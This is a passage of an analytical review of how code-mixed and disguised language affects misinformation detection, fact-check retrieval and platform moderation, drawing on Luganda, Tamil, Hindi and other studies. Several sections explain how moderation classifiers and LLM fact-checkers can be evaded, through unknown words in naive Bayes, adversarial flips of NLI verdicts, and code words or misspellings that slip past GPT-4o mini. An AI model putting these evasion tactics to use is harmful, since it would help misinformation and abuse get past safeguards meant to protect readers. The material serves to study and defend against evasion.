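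Researchers gathered 12,049 tweets and 430,075 Facebook posts from March to July 2020. The tweets came from searches for Luganda broadcasters, political figures and public-information hashtags, and the Facebook posts came mostly from broadcasters' pages. Two annotators labelled posts about COVID-19, practising on the same posts before labelling separate sets. The researchers checked some of the information against the health ministry's Facebook page.

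The resulting dataset has 1,045 labelled posts, of which 613 contain misinformation and 432 do not. Most of the posts with misinformation denied that COVID-19 existed in Uganda. Only 316 posts mix the two languages, while 719 are entirely in Luganda and the other 10 are unaccounted for. The labels don't record which posts are mixed, so there is no separate score for the mixed posts.

The models used only counts of single words or of two- and three-word sequences. Nabende and colleagues tested them by cross-validation, training on nine-tenths of the posts, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every post had been used for testing. The best model, a variant of naive Bayes, classified 78.19% of posts correctly. Labeling every post as misinformation would have been correct for 58.7%.

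It is better to compare the models with a rule based only on the platform. About 76% of the Facebook posts contained misinformation, but only 13% of the tweets did, so labelling every Facebook post as misinformation and every tweet as harmless would have been 79.1% accurate, slightly better than the best model. The models weren't given the platform's name, but they could have inferred it from words such as *StaySafeUG*, one of the hashtags in the Twitter search. They probably learnt more than the platform, because the best model's AUC was 0.823 and the rule's would have been 0.760.

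Even a much better score would say little about evasion. The test posts came from the same pages and months as the training posts, so a model could do well by recognising a few claims that people kept repeating in similar words. Someone who wants to evade the classifier would avoid those words. In its basic form, naive Bayes computes

*S* = ln(613 / 432) + Σ ln(Pr(*w* | misinformation) / Pr(*w* | no misinformation)),

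with one term in the sum for each known word *w*, and labels the post misinformation if *S* is above zero. An unknown word adds nothing. A post made up entirely of unknown words would therefore score 0.35, and the classifier would flag it. On most platforms, where harmless posts are the majority, the same method would start below zero and let the post through. The effect of hiding words from such a classifier thus depends on how common misinformation was in its training data.

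### What the surveys found

For their 2021 survey, Srivastava and Singh looked for research on fake news in code-mixed languages and found none. They also found none on code-mixed misinformation about health, politics or emergencies. The Luganda study was also published in 2021.

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages*, Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer (2024) narrowed 188 papers to 106 on datasets and detection methods. These papers named code-switching as a difficulty only four times, and a lack of data 63 times. Wang and colleagues write that people may mix languages to avoid detection, but they describe no test of this.

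The largest dataset with code-mixed posts that Wang and colleagues list is PolitiKweli, which contains 29,510 political tweets in Swahili, English and mixtures of the two. A BERT-based classifier reached an F1 score of 0.62 on Swahili–English text. The survey also covers fake news in the Dravidian languages of southern India, with collections of 5,091 and 26,000 items. One system for code-mixed Malayalam combines three standard classifiers that use word frequencies. All of this work concerns text as people wrote it, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison between mixed posts and single-language versions of the same posts.

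### Searching for an earlier fact-check

False claims often cross language borders. *MultiClaimNet* (2025), a dataset that groups fact-checked claims that repeat each other, reports an average of 2.4 to 3.8 languages per multilingual group. If a platform can match a new post to an existing fact-check, nobody has to check the claim again. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a research competition, set this problem, including matches between languages. Most studies of this matching problem still cover English or a few other well-resourced languages, according to *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025).

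The search usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from text. The system ranks stored fact-checks by how similar their embeddings are to the post's. If code-mixing shifts the post's embedding away from that of the right fact-check, that fact-check can fall in the ranking.

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, measured how well systems find the matching fact-check after a claim has been edited. They tested several kinds of edit that social media users make, including rewriting a claim in Nigerian Pidgin. Like code-mixed text, Pidgin puts unfamiliar words and grammar next to familiar English, though it isn't code-mixing. GPT-4o rewrote the claims and then checked that the same fact-check still applied. The systems were scored by mean average precision. When each claim has one correct match, this is the average of 1/*r*, where *r*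 is the position of the match in the list of results.

With Pidgin, the score of all-mpnet-base-v2, a small, widely used embedding model, fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the score of the much larger NV-Embed-v2 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Using a second model to reorder the top 50 results reduced the small model's loss from 8.5 points to 6.3, but reordering can't recover a fact-check that the first search left out.

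Two other remedies worked better. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite each Pidgin claim in a standard form raised the small model's score to 0.73, and training the model on pairs of original and edited claims raised it to 0.80. Unfamiliar claims were a much bigger problem than Pidgin, at least for the large model, which scored only 0.64 on new claims from fact-checking organisations.

*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested search with real code-mixing. Three of the researchers rewrote English queries as English–Chinese and English–Japanese mixtures and left the documents in English. One of the tests, TREC-COVID, has 50 questions about COVID-19 and 171,332 scientific documents, so it is a fair stand-in for searching for medical evidence. A typical mixed query is "Will SARS-CoV2 infected people develop immunity, 交叉保护是否可能?", where the Chinese means "is cross-protection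 possible?" The scores below have a maximum of 100 and are higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Search method | English | English–Chinese | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 55.62 | 46.43 | 43.48 |
| e5-large-v2 (mainly English) | 66.64 | 50.42 | 45.34 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 71.56 | 56.54 | 53.85 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 89.43 | 81.66 | 78.63 |
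| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.68 | 89.72 | 88.14 |

Every method got worse, though the newest large model lost only five to seven points. Multilingual training alone did not prevent the drop, since multilingual-e5-large lost almost as much as its English counterpart in the Chinese test. Missing vocabulary caused part of the drop. When Zeng and colleagues added Chinese words to e5-large-v2, giving each word the average embedding of its English translations, the score on mixed queries rose from 50.42 to 64.26.

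An evader might cause larger losses than these. The rewriters had instructions to keep names and technical terms unchanged unless the other language had a widely used equivalent, and searches depend most on those words. The researchers also didn't test romanised text, which caused more trouble than mixing did in the Bangla guard-model test. And most of the queries are questions, not claims. A wider test included claims about climate change from the Climate-FEVER dataset, but the published score averages five search tasks. For the smaller Qwen3 model, mixing in Chinese lowered that average from 73.67 to 69.69.

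### Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim

The last step is natural language inference, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Contradiction means that the claim is refuted, entailment that it is supported, and neutral that there isn't enough evidence. The attacks by Tan and Joty therefore apply more directly to this step than to any other part of moderation. If an attack changed a model's prediction from contradiction to entailment, as in their aircraft example, the model would label a refuted claim as supported.

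This is an inference from one task to another, and some differences make the attack harder. Tan and Joty's programs could alter both sentences, but an attacker writing a post controls only the claim. The evidence may be a whole article, which gives the model several chances to detect a contradiction. But the attacker doesn't need the model to label the claim as supported. If the pipeline acts only on refuted claims, a label of "not enough evidence" is just as useful to the attacker as "supported".

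Large language models can become much less likely to refute claims when the language changes, even without mixing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a professional fact-check as evidence, minus the sentences that gave away the verdict. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

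| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00 | 58.42 |
| German | 70.53 | 63.68 |
| Greek | 24.74 | 46.84 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21 | 51.05 |
| Romanian | 17.89 | 34.21 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53 | 42.63 |

The accuracy figures seem to show how often a model answered "refuted", whether or not that was correct. Llama scored 70.53% on the German claims under a rule that accepts only "refuted", although only 57% of those claims carry that label. This matters less for Romanian, where 90% of the claims were refuted. The comparison between the Romanian claims and their translations is also the most reliable, because the original claims in different languages were not translations of each other.

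Translating a mixed post before checking it might help in the same way, but the evidence is divided. Wang and colleagues cite work in which translating into a better-resourced language lowered accuracy by 23% when a detector had to choose between several categories of fake news.

Shah also showed that a poor search can lead to a wrong verdict. When Shah removed some of the sentences most similar to the claim, Llama's English score fell from 80% to 55.79%. Replacing random sentences with unrelated ones did much less harm. So some irrelevant text in the search results may matter little, as long as the search also finds the passage relevant to the claim.

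*A New Dataset for Natural Language Inference from Code-mixed Conversations* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020) uses natural mixing. Its premises are 400 snippets of Hindi–English film dialogue, and bilinguals wrote 2,240 mixed hypotheses about them. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise is the right kind of reasoning for fact-checking, and the language is realistic, but film dialogue is very unlike a fact-checker's article.

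HiFACT, a set of 1,500 claims by the chief ministers of India's 28 states, is the closest thing to a complete fact-checking test on code-mixed text. *HiFACTMix* (Thakur, Sharma and Chopra, 2025) takes the claims from speeches, interviews and social media posts and pairs each with written evidence. About 55% of the words in the claims are English. The paper's system chose the correct verdict from four options for 84.3% of the test claims, compared with 75.2% for a model pretrained on code-mixed text.

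This result probably doesn't measure fact-checking. As described, the system bases its verdict on the claim alone and retrieves evidence afterwards to write an explanation, so it would be classifying claims by their wording. But Thakur and colleagues credit 5.8 points of accuracy to better retrieval, which couldn't change the verdict in the system they describe. They also call the fourth verdict "unverified" in one place and "partially false" in another. They didn't test English or Hindi versions of the claims, so the effect of code-mixing is unknown.

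*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports that an internal signal of truthfulness in language models survives in artificially mixed Hindi–English. However, the study concerns false statements that a model generates itself, and a model can't be relied on to distinguish users' true claims from false ones.

### Attacks on misinformation detectors

Researchers do attack misinformation detectors in other ways. In 2024, the CheckThat! fact-checking competition added a task on fooling credibility classifiers, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search for the same purpose.

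The nearest test to code-mixing uses fully translated text. Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, stored 5,000 false English headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. They had GPT-4o mini expand each headline into a few lines and translate the result into five languages. Their detector retrieved the most similar stored headline and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether the two texts matched. It caught 95.2% of the false texts in Hindi and 96.4% to 97.9% in Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of the true texts in Hindi, slightly less than the 14.8% it flagged with plain English headlines.

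Without the stored headlines, Llama recognised only 53.3% of the false English headlines and 68.6% of the true ones, so the system's accuracy came mostly from retrieval. But the test made retrieval easy, because the database contained the original of every false text. A new false claim would have no match and would probably go undetected in any language.

Aldahoul and Zaki also translated each text once, without searching for a version the detector would miss. A mixed version of a stored headline might be easier to match than a full translation, since it keeps some of the English words. Romanised spelling or a deliberate choice of which words to replace could make matching harder.

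## How social media users mix languages to avoid moderation

Some social media users say they mix languages to get posts past moderation, but nobody has counted them or tested whether it works. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, in which users also gave more ordinary reasons for mixing languages.

### What Tamil speakers said

Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, studied Tamil speakers for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington. They drew on three sources:

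- an online survey of 147 frequent social media users in November and December 2024;
- interviews with 17 people, including content creators, moderators, digital rights advocates and platform staff;
- a discussion with 10 computer scientists who work on Tamil.

Almost all the survey respondents (138) were in India. CDT found them through a partner organisation, some of the interviewees and a Tamil forum on Reddit, so people with complaints about moderation may have been more likely to answer. The percentages describe this group and not Tamil speakers in general.

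Interviewees said people often combine Tamil with English, as in "super-a-irukku" ("it's great"), and type Tamil in Latin letters because Tamil keyboards are hard to find. Some also said they might try to avoid moderation by mixing languages, using romanised spelling or writing in "algospeak", coded wording meant to be clear to readers but not to automated filters.

Bhatia and Elswah don't report how many people said this. The claim comes from the interviews, so at most 17 people said it, and several of the interviewees worked for platforms. The published survey results don't cover people's reasons for mixing languages.

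Most of the examples in the interviews do not combine words from two languages. One advocate described people who replace the everyday Tamil word for "dog" with the classical one, or reverse its letters. An activist mentioned asterisks, and other users blurred or cropped images.

Many respondents had reason to avoid moderation. About 58% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Of these 83 people, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, 11 gave political reasons and 12 said they had broken the rules. Only one chose "They don't understand my language".

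Bhatia and Elswah didn't test whether the tactics worked. A user whose mixed-language post stays up can't tell whether an unmixed version would have stayed up too. Tamil speakers who used the tactics still reported removals and repeated account suspensions.

### Tactics in four languages

CDT carried out similar studies of Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili and Quechua (a group of indigenous languages of the Andes). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results, including survey answers from 562 people. The second column of the table gives the percentage who said a platform had removed or restricted their posts.

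| Language | Removed or restricted (%) | Tactics involving a choice of language | Other tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8 | Mixed and romanised Tamil | Asterisks, extra spaces, reversed letters, cropped or blurred images |
| Quechua | 42.2 | Posting in Quechua instead of Spanish | None listed |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4 | None listed | Changed letters, Arabic without its dots, emojis, avoiding certain words, adding unrelated posts |
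| Kiswahili | 22.4 | None listed | None listed |

Users of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili also organised mass reporting of posts they wanted removed and asked civil society groups to intervene, but neither tactic disguises a post.

Tamil is therefore the only one of the four languages for which the researchers list mixing as a tactic. Even for Tamil, they say people mix languages and romanise "for ease and convenience", which sounds more like a habit than an attempt to evade moderation.

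The Quechua tactic depends on a lack of moderation in that language. Interviewees said that posts that a platform would probably remove in Spanish often stayed up in Quechua, and one major company had hired speakers of indigenous languages as moderators only a few years earlier. Mixing Quechua with Spanish might work less well, because a filter or a Spanish-speaking moderator could recognise the Spanish words.

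To avoid moderation, Maghrebi Arabic speakers mostly altered letters in words or used a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Many North Africans also write Arabic in Latin letters or mix it with another language, but Elswah and colleagues discuss this as a difficulty for classifiers, not as a way to avoid them.

In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. Some of the Kiswahili researchers said that people often use code-mixed hashtags to incite attacks while evading detection. The paper's example is *#TupataneTuesday* ("let's meet on Tuesday"), which protesters used. The hashtag itself is not abusive, and the experts were describing other people's motives. Elswah worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

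### Abuse, habit and wrongful removal

Some evidence supports the view that mixing languages protects abusers. Tamil interviewees complained of bilingual slurs, and one journalist said that platforms never removed caste-based slurs in Tamil, even after users had supplied lists of them. The activist who mentioned asterisks had often faced harassment and may therefore have been describing the harassers' methods. Classifiers can miss this kind of abuse, as Chebolu and colleagues found with romanised Hindi slurs.

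Abusers may not need to disguise their language where moderation is weak. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from APC, a network of civil society groups, describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 hateful advertisements to Meta in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14 of them as written and three more after small changes.

Other users see evasion as a defence against wrongful removal. Platforms had removed several Tamil interviewees' posts about the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), an armed separatist group that Sri Lanka defeated in 2009. Some of the posts were old newspaper clippings shared as history. One interviewee said a platform had removed a picture of a friend holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with Tamil nationalism. A journalist said platforms left up abuse aimed at her but removed the screenshots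 she posted of it.

The interviewees give only one side, and some of the removals may have followed the platforms' rules. Some platforms and governments classify the LTTE as a terrorist organisation, and a moderator may find it hard to tell a post that archives material about the group from one that pays tribute to it. Still, the interviewees describe speech that many people would want a platform to allow.

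Most users who mix languages are probably not trying to avoid moderation. A computer scientist told Shahid and colleagues that many people treat code-mixed data as low quality, although it is simply how users in non-English-speaking countries write. A platform that treated mixing as a warning sign would therefore mostly penalise people for writing as they usually do. If, for example, 300 of 1,000 posts mixed languages by habit and 3 did so to avoid moderation, the platform would flag 100 habitual posts for every evasive one.

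### Protection or censorship

Tan and Joty recognised that a classifier better at handling mixed-language text can protect people from abuse, but that a government could also use it to strengthen automated censorship.

Tamil speakers face a real risk of censorship. Platform employees told Bhatia and Elswah that companies often comply with government requests to remove posts and give users little notice. One former moderator thought that criticism of the government drew the same response in Tamil and in English. A classifier that handles code-mixed Tamil well would help platforms enforce rules more reliably, whether those rules prohibit threats or criticism of officials.

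Those who put protection first favour training and testing classifiers on mixed text and hiring moderators who know both languages. Tattle, an Indian group, already publishes a list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages and adds code-mixed terms and misspellings as they appear. Such a list can help a reviewer or classifier recognise an unfamiliar slur.

People who fear censorship would put more weight on limits on moderation and openness about it. Bhatia and Elswah recommend that platforms tell users when and why they have acted on a post, offer an appeal, and disclose whether a government asked for the removal. Elswah and colleagues add that secrecy encourages evasion, because users who don't understand or trust the rules feel they have to get around them.

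The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a system that classifies mixed text more accurately should also flag fewer harmless texts. In the Tamil–English test, the system flagged more harmless texts when they were mixed, so people who write mixed text would benefit from a more accurate system. Better training data can't resolve the conflict where the classifier accurately enforces an unjust rule.

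### How much disguise readers can follow

Anyone who disguises a public message risks losing readers along with the filter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, try to measure this trade-off. They write *d* for the amount of disguise and model the share of readers who still understand a message as

*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + *e*^(*α*(*d* − *β*))).

Here *β* is the point at which half the readers are lost, and *α* sets how suddenly it happens. If *β* is 3 altered words and *α* is 1.5, then 95% of readers understand a message with one altered word and only 5% understand one with five. If *D*(*d*) is the chance of detection, someone who wants to evade moderation would choose the *d* that maximises

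*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)).

"Majority Understandable Modulation" is the researchers' term for the point at which most readers can no longer understand disguised text. That point depends on what readers already know, so a close community can follow more heavily disguised writing than the general public.

Researchers wrote 20 English sentences containing false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o picked out the words that mattered most to its decision that each sentence was misinformation. A researcher then altered these words step by step, using seven strategies at five levels, to make 700 versions. Seven language models, standing in for human readers, tried to detect the misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words.

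The table shows roughly how many altered words it took for GPT-4o mini's success rate on each task to fall below half.

| Strategy | Detection fails | Reconstruction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that isn't a real word | not reached | not reached |
| Misspelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | about 5 | not reached |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
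| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Fillies and colleagues also report 3.7 for detecting code words, but 2.7 fits better with their finding that four code words got 80% of the sentences past the model.

For all seven models, code words were the most effective at preventing detection, but they made the text unreadable before detection failed. With simple misspellings, the model could still read the text and still detected the claim. Only real-word misspellings and phonetic spellings left a range in which the model missed most of the misinformation but could still recover most of the words, and both required four or five changes to reach that range.

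The test of understanding required a reconstructed word to be at least 95% similar to the original, which is too strict because a reader who understood the meaning but chose a different word would fail. A Hindi speaker who translated *paise ki barbadi* as "money down the drain" instead of "a waste of money" would also fail. This strictness may explain why paraphrases, which people usually understand, did so badly.

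None of the seven strategies mixes languages, and all the sentences were in English. Code words are the closest match to language mixing, because both replace a whole word with one the reader has to know. But a code word must be explained to each new audience, whereas bilingual readers already know the second language. Spelling by sound resembles romanised text, where readers are used to several spellings of a word.

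For mixed text, the curve would probably have a different shape. Suppose that 60% of an account's followers know both Hindi and English, and the rest know only English. Once the most important phrase is in Hindi, the share of followers who understand the post falls from 100% to about 60%, and adding more Hindi hardly lowers it further. If only 40% know both languages, that first phrase is enough to keep most followers from understanding the post. Mixing is therefore a plausible way to disguise posts within a bilingual community, but it works poorly for messages meant for the whole internet.

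### How often people disguise toxic words

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often toxic words take an altered or coded form, though there is no comparable count of code-mixing used as a disguise. The researchers collected 620,045 posts about games from the Chinese platform Weibo and from Reddit. Most of the analysis concerns otome games, romance games made mainly for women. The researchers used a language model to find toxic posts and the words that made them toxic, then sorted the resulting terms by hand. There were 4,013 different terms on Weibo and 606 on Reddit.

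| Form of the toxic term | Weibo (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49 | 16.17 |
| Letter codes | 6.58 | 5.11 |
| Similar-sounding or similar-looking characters, or symbols | 5.03 | 0.33 |
| Emojis | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Any of these | 39.89 | 22.77 |

Two-thirds of the altered or coded terms on Weibo were slang, which fans may use to show group membership. Excluding slang reduces the share of altered or coded terms from 39.89% to 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues say the posts alone can't establish why people chose these words.

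The letter codes come closest to language mixing. Some shorten English phrases, and others use the initials of Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. A Pinyin code in a Chinese post changes the script but not the language, so even the 6.58% figure is too high as a measure of mixing. The study was also unlikely to find much mixing, since a language-identification program classed 99% of the Weibo posts as Chinese.

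The percentages count each term once, however often people used it, so they don't show what share of toxic posts contain a disguise. They are also lower bounds, because the researchers started from posts that their model had classified as toxic. The count therefore leaves out any disguise that prevented detection.

### Who reviews the posts

A mixed post that a classifier can't judge may go to a person who doesn't know the language. Bhatia and Elswah found that large American platforms mostly apply one set of rules worldwide and hire moderators for their English. According to company staff, software sometimes translates Tamil posts into English and the reviewer never learns what the original language was. Companies that employ Tamil speakers don't always give them Tamil posts. One policy employee said this keeps decisions consistent worldwide.

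Some smaller services, including several online forums and Indian platforms, hire Tamil speakers, who can discuss unclear cases with the people who write the rules. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum with about three million users, assigns moderators by both language and country. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are more satisfied, but doubt the method would suit a much larger platform.

Large companies also contract out much of their moderation. Elswah and colleagues identified Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix as the four main contractors for the languages other than Tamil. Moderators usually received two weeks of training and then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Kenyan moderators handled most of the Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania,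 and a few Quechua speakers had to cover very different varieties of the language.

Platforms' automated tools, which include classifiers, lists of banned words and programs that recognise copies of known images, have similar gaps. Experts told Shahid and colleagues that language-identification software confuses Tamil–English with Kannada–English and Telugu–English, and that data-collection tools often label romanised or mixed text as English. One employee said such errors had prevented a company from sending posts to moderators who knew the language.

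Outsiders can't easily tell how good the companies' own tools are. A former policy employee told Bhatia and Elswah that one American company had deployed a hate-speech classifier for Tamil and Sinhala, apparently called "Green Lantern", after the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. The company kept it secret, and the employee wasn't sure whether the usual lack of moderation was because the company lacked the technology or because it chose not to use it.

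### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement "over the next few years". RTÉ quotes the company as saying it will rely less on outside contractors. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, people will still oversee the systems and make the most important decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account.

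Meta seems to have moved faster than that wording suggests. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that large language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, citing four people familiar with the matter. Human review of some kinds of content could fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also limits the 90% figure to specific formats, despite its headline. APC's article applies the figure to all of Meta's moderation, which goes further than either account of the report.

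APC also says that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some in the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (passage quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they should have left up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

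Meta rejects the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It also says the systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and adapt to slang and regional code words, according to My Startup World's *Meta supercharges support and safety with new AI tools*.

Replacing human reviewers with AI could improve the moderation of mixed Tamil if the reviewers saw only poor English translations, but it would probably make moderation worse if they knew both languages. Meta's 13% drop in mistakes is an average across languages, so it doesn't show whether moderation of mixed Tamil improved. Suppose that 5% of the test posts were in languages like Tamil and that human reviewers made mistakes equally often in every language. If mistakes rose by half in those languages and fell by 16% in all the others,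 the overall number would still fall by 13%.
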